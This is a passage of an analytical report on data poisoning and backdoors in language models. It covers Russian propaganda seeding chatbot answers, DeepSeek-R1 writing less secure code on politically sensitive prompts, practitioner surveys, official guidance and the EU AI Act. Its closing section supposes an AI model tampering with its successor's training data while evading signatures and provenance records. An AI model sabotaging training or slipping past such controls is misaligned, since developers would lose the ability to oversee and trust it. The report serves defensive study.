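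The critics ran their own test in April 2025. From each of two countries, they put 13 questions to four chatbots four times, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used it to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The critics therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, and see little evidence of deliberate manipulation.

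The low percentages are reassuring about everyday use, but data voids and manipulation do not seem to be mutually exclusive explanations for the errors. A propagandist who knows that chatbots rely on whatever they can find would write about subjects nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Poisoned training data would also probably work best on obscure subjects, because few clean documents would contradict it. Errors on obscure subjects therefore fit both explanations.

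Studies probably differ in their results largely because they ask different questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that rates news sites for disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Centrum.cz reports that when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR made 30 queries, chatbots cited the Pravda network in two.

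The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses such results to estimate that chatbots give people in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The calculation has four steps and relies on survey data, Google search trends and other rough figures. If each step were too high by a factor of two, the total would be 16 times too high.

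#### What Common Crawl contains

The strongest evidence on training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched the Common Crawl web archive, which held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. One monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it.

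DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned any propaganda from the archive. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue the article word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were written, so the researchers used older propaganda. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a fake news site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

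The second result could mean that Meta filtered out the site, or that the model trained on the site's pages without memorising them, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times. A model that can reproduce the RT article doesn't necessarily present its claims as true when asked about the laboratories.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in the sense that propaganda is in the archive and a model learned some of it, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network has changed any model's answers. DFRLab also concludes that the only remedy is an expensive full retraining. That looks too pessimistic, because fine-tuning on clean data removed most of a planted preference in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

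Common Crawl also misses some propaganda by accident. Several sites in Glassbridge, a network linked to Chinese public-relations firms, use scripts to load their articles. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages.

Keeping known propaganda sites out of training data is easier than removing their influence later. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose training data excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The model's developers believe they are the first to filter state propaganda from a language model's data in this way. A list of banned sites has to be kept up to date, and it doesn't catch claims that other sites have copied.

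### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly because they object to AI companies using their work or to AI in general. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture so that it looks almost the same to a person but misleads a model trained on it. This is the kind of clean-label poisoning that Shafahi and colleagues studied, and it is meant to deter companies from collecting pictures without permission.

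Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to feed corrupted text to the web crawlers that gather training data. A source claimed to The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. If that is true, they may know which filters their text has to get past.

There is little sign so far that any of this has harmed a commercial model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives no example of such harm, and Futurism says only that Poison Fountain could "in theory" cause serious trouble at a large enough scale.

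The experiments on pretraining suggest why protesters would find it hard to damage a model by poisoning its training data. They want models to get worse at everything, but models have the most clean text to learn from on ordinary subjects. The 250 documents made models write gibberish only after a trigger phrase, which would hardly inconvenience ordinary users. Developers could also learn what to look for from the publicity that a protest needs.

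TechRadar argues that the same poisoned data could do more harm to unintended targets such as hospitals, banks and government agencies than to ChatGPT, because these institutions often use models trained on narrower data with fewer checks.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 programming tasks. The researchers added short phrases, irrelevant to the task, to the instructions that precede it, for example that the code was for a financial institution or that the client was in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions of the instructions on every task, five times each,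 for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

When the instructions contained no added phrase, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-weight model, so DeepSeek-R1's code was not unusually insecure in general. The share of its programs with flaws rose to 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

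CrowdStrike apparently based its headline figure of "up to 50%" on the worst of 120 altered versions of the instructions. The rate of flawed programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. Each version produced only 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs where about 48 would be normal. Even if the phrases had no effect, the worst of 120 versions could reach about 25% by chance. The significant results for three related subjects are more convincing than the headline figure.

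A language model also graded the programs, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85. Grading mistakes that were equally likely for all programs would tend to hide a real difference, but if the model graded code more harshly because it mentioned Uyghurs, that could create a false one.

#### Deliberate or accidental?

VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules, a word that suggests a deliberate attack. Someone could certainly build such an attack, since AISLE's backdoor responded to work on the Linux kernel and another could respond to the name of a persecuted group in the same way. The groups affected in DeepSeek's case are ones that the Chinese government has targeted.

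DeepSeek-R1 also has political behaviour in its weights. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without any external filter, and it still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan for the task. Western models almost always wrote the code.

But an open refusal fits poorly with a hidden attack, because it warns the people the attacker wants to harm. The insecure code would also be a poor means of sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system passed the test, and the flaws were of common kinds that a security review would look for. AISLE's models, by contrast, inserted malicious code every time. Someone who thinks the flaws were deliberate could reply that a small effect is easier to deny, but the same could be said of almost any bad result.

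CrowdStrike itself considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may have learned from this to associate certain names with something bad, and that association may then have affected the code it wrote. Similarly, training a model on nineteenth-century bird names also changed its answers on other subjects.

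The accidental explanation seems more likely because it accounts for both the refusals and the weak effect, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. The best evidence would be DeepSeek's training data, or versions of the model saved before and after its political training.

A smaller model, made by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, often showed the same bias more strongly. Apparently a company's model can pick up such a bias from another model's answers, even if the company never sees the data that caused it.

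### No confirmed backdoor in a deployed model

News coverage from the six months to October 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of a hostile backdoor trained into a model that people were using. Articles warning of the danger tend to rely on experiments. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, for example, cites the study of 250 poisoned documents. Vectra AI found no analyst report or survey that gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens.

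The absence of known backdoor attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most crimes. The other attacks in this section left signs that somebody was bound to notice. ByteDance's training project went wrong, Gmail received floods of false reports, and the Pravda network publishes its articles on the open web. A good backdoor leaves no such sign. If attackers had planted five backdoors and each had a one in ten chance of discovery, there would still be a 59% chance that nobody had found any of them.

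Outsiders also have little to examine. Developers rarely publish their training data, so nobody else can search it for poison. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, as The Hacker News points out, and the developers of most leading commercial models don't release them. A company might also keep an attack quiet. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but publicly confirmed the dismissal only after rumours spread in October.

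Investigators may blame something else for the damage a backdoor causes. Suppose a backdoor makes a coding model leave a flaw in a bank's software, and thieves exploit it. The bank's investigators find the flaw and perhaps learn that a model wrote it. They would still have no particular reason to suspect sabotage, because good models leave security flaws in 16% to 19% of ordinary programs in tests like CrowdStrike's.

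The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, and most attackers have easier options. Malware in a model file takes control of a computer as soon as someone loads the file. A false web page can change a chatbot's answers within a day. A backdoor mainly suits attackers who can wait, such as intelligence services, and they are also the least likely to get caught.

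## Surveys of practitioners, official guidance and legal duties

Companies might admit in an anonymous survey to attacks they would never announce. But surveys have so far revealed little about how common poisoning is, mainly because respondents count very different things as attacks.

### What practitioners say has happened

An early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), measured practitioners' worries about attacks more than their experience of them. It drew on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. When interviewers asked which attack would harm the organisation most, 10 answers named poisoning, 6 model theft and 4 backdoors. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could give only one.) Poisoning may have come top partly because of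 Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. Only 5 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst thought such attacks looked "futuristic".

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. Asked what had happened, nine gave answers that were blank or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and five described attacks on machine learning. Three of those five attacks involved misleading inputs, and two of the three respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had done it on purpose.

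The other two answers described poisoning, one in almost no detail. The other involved insiders with a grievance, like the ByteDance intern. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work.

The same survey included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, to check how carefully people were answering. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

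IO, which sells security and compliance services, reported a much higher figure in September 2025. It said 26% of the organisations it surveyed in the UK and US had suffered data poisoning in the past year. The market research firm Censuswide ran the survey of 3,001 security managers for ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025). If their answers were right, about 780 organisations suffered poisoning in one year, yet the public record contains hardly any confirmed cases.

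Only an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model can have its training data poisoned, and a security manager may know little about that data. IO's description of poisoning also includes "manipulating outcomes", which could cover almost any misuse of an AI system. Respondents may have counted as poisoning false web pages that a chatbot repeated, malware in a downloaded model file, or poor-quality data that nobody had tampered with.

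The word "poisoning" has since taken on an even looser meaning. ITPro describes what Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning", in which companies hide prompts behind buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. The prompts tell the user's AI assistant to remember a brand as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 examples from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. These planted instructions affect an assistant's memory but not its training data.

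In the 2022 survey, 2 of the 24 people who reported an attack described poisoning. If the same share of IO's positive answers were correct, its 26% figure would fall to about 2%. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is only a rough illustration of how much the figure depends on what respondents count as poisoning.

Other organisations may have suffered an attack without knowing it. In February 2026 ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled 681 professionals in Europe. A third did not know whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation. Such attacks use AI to attack a target and need not involve poisoning, which is probably even harder to notice.

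In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They surveyed only 12 people and tested six such links, so some of the pattern could be chance.

### Who can reach the training data

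Survey questions about access are more reliable than questions about attacks, because practitioners usually know who can change their data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases and could not in 71.6%. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker must be able to alter the training data and also give the finished model an input. Outsiders could do both in only 4.7% of cases, or about 13 of the 271.

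Researchers usually assume a more powerful attacker. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier review, they altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The survey used the share of data from public sources as a rough measure of what an outsider could alter. That share was rarely between 10% and 30%, because practitioners tended to use either no public data or a lot of it. The measure usually overstates what an attacker could alter, since an attacker would rarely control everything a company takes from the web.

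However, the 4.7% figure understates the exposure, because it leaves out insiders, such as the labellers in the earlier survey, and poisoned data that enters a public source before the company collects it. Among practitioners whose own training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of that data from public sources.

Downloaded models expose more companies to sabotage than outside access to training data does. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, about seven times the share who reported that outsiders had access to their training data. For these companies, checking where a model came from may matter more than guarding their own training examples. The survey dates from mid-2023 and left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how companies use language models now.

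### Official guidance, from design to operation

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint voluntary advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The advice covers six stages in the life of an AI system.

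While planning and designing the system, the owner should work out who might attack it and how. The guidance is most detailed on data collection. The owner should use authoritative sources where possible, inspect each dataset before accepting it, and digitally sign it on arrival. For data from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting an item, such as a captioned picture, only if it appears on many different websites. An organisation that lacks the resources to check web data properly should not use it.

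Counting how many websites agree would stop someone who buys one expired domain. It would work less well against the Pravda network, which had more than 190 sites that could all repeat the same claim. A developer would have to count independent owners instead, and propagandists try to hide who owns their sites.

During the building stage, the owner should look for statistical oddities in the data and clean it before every round of training or fine-tuning. The software should also check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the owner should stop the training and audit the whole database. After testing, any new data or user feedback that enters the model needs the same protection as the original training data. Spammers, for example, used Gmail's feedback button to submit false labels.

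Once the system is in use, the owner should restrict access, monitor inputs and outputs, and keep reassessing the risks. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that a slow decline in performance probably means the world has changed since the training data was collected, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This could help detect a crude attempt to ruin a model, but not a backdoor.

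The agencies suggest adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, but five months later Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data does little to stop a backdoor from taking hold. The added data may still dilute false labels on common kinds of example.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, sets out possible defences by type of attack. Before training, a developer can clean the data and compare downloaded files with published hashes. During training, they can use methods that tolerate some bad examples, such as having several models vote. After training, they can try to reconstruct a trigger or inspect the model for signs of a backdoor. The taxonomy is a reference work, and following it does not certify anything as safe. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it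 warned that developers have "no foolproof defense".

### What the recommended measures stop

Several of the agencies' ten recommended practices, such as encrypting data and erasing old drives, mainly keep data secret, and an encrypted file can still contain poisoned data. The measures most relevant to sabotage record where data came from, show whether it has changed, limit who can change it, or make it possible to restore an earlier version.

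The hash of a file changes if anyone alters even one label in it. Suppose the lender in the earlier example records the hash of its 1,000 past cases. If someone later adds the ten fake cases with the secret reference code, the hash will no longer match, and the lender can refuse to train on the file. But if the fake cases were already in the file when the lender recorded the hash, it will still match, because a hash shows only whether the data has changed, not whether it was sound to begin with.

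Another weakness of hashes is that an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature solves this because only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The agencies want the original dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it.

The same technique works for finished models. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it, and anyone who downloads the model uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. This check would detect an open-weight model that a stranger had altered and uploaded as the original, but not a backdoor planted by the publisher or poisoned data that the publisher unknowingly trained on. Practice Fusion's pain alert would also have passed, because the company could have signed the alert itself.

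A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The agencies recommend an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not remove them. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the later ones. If an owner discovers that one supplier's data was poisoned, they can use the record to find all of it, remove it and retrain. Reese and colleagues also urge organisations to vet their sources and keep checking provenance. But a provenance record cannot show whether a supplier was honest. It would correctly list the dishonest annotator whom Rando and Tramèr studied as the source of 2,100 labels.

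Restricting access is the simplest protection against people who don't need to change the data or code. An intern would have found it harder to tamper with ByteDance's training code for two months if every change had needed a colleague's approval. Restrictions do little against people whose job is to make changes, such as labellers, and nothing against strangers who post on websites that a developer will later copy.

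Clean copies let an owner undo an attack. The agencies recommend storing each permanent change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old data. After a wave of false spam reports, a company could then restore its earlier data and filter. But it is difficult to know which copy is clean. A company that keeps copies for 90 days and discovers a backdoor a year after it was planted has only poisoned copies left. Keeping copies longer may conflict with the agencies' advice to hold no more data than necessary.

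The mathematics of hashes and signatures makes them reliable at detecting changes if people use them properly, but there is very little evidence on whether companies that adopt the full set of measures suffer less sabotage. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many stemmed from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. It suggests that access control may help against direct attacks on AI, but it found little scientific work on which practices do. Better evidence would require comparable incident reports, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that practical standards for collecting them are still missing.

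The agencies call filtering malicious material out of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this advice law. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and what the Act calls model poisoning, which is tampering with pretrained components used in training. The Article doesn't specify a technique or how much poisoning a system must tolerate.

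A lender's model for deciding which people get loans is high-risk under the Act. A spam filter generally is not.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in lending or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

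The words "where appropriate" give providers considerable discretion. Grosse and colleagues consider them crucial because access to data and models differs so much between companies that no single list of attacks fits them all. A provider that trains only on its own records could reasonably spend less on checking web data, but a careless provider could use the same words to justify doing very little. Grosse and colleagues also found that companies whose staff knew more about security did not restrict access more than others, and conclude that regulation is needed.

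The Article would have done little about Practice Fusion, because the duty to resist tampering concerns unauthorised outsiders and the company planted the alert itself. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a simple alert might not count as AI.

### What frontier developers say they do

The agencies want developers of large general-purpose models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, to describe how they filtered the data, and to provide test results showing that the filters work. The certificate is fairly easy to give because it covers only known material, so a developer that never checked for poisoned data could still provide one. The test results would be more informative, but outsiders can't repeat the tests because developers rarely publish the data.

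The security information that developers publish is mostly about theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described controls such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how much data can leave its network. Two-person approval would also hinder an employee who wanted to alter the weights, but a limit on outgoing data would not, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out.

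AI developers also have to consider a new insider threat from their own models, which they use to write training code and to prepare and grade training data. A model could in principle tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists this as one way a model might cause harm.

The measures described above were designed for people, and some work poorly against AI models. Access restrictions don't keep out a model whose assigned task is to edit the data. If it works under an engineer's account, its changes will carry that engineer's valid signature, and the provenance record will wrongly attribute them to the engineer. Giving each AI agent its own key would correct the attribution, but someone would still have to judge whether the edits were sound. *Winter Soldier* showed that text can teach a model something hidden without containing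 anything a reviewer would recognise.

If such tampering were discovered, the developer would have few established procedures to follow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says existing response plans largely fail to cover attacks on a model's integrity and incidents caused by misaligned models. It finds no clear way to detect the damage in these cases, trace who or what caused it, or repair it.
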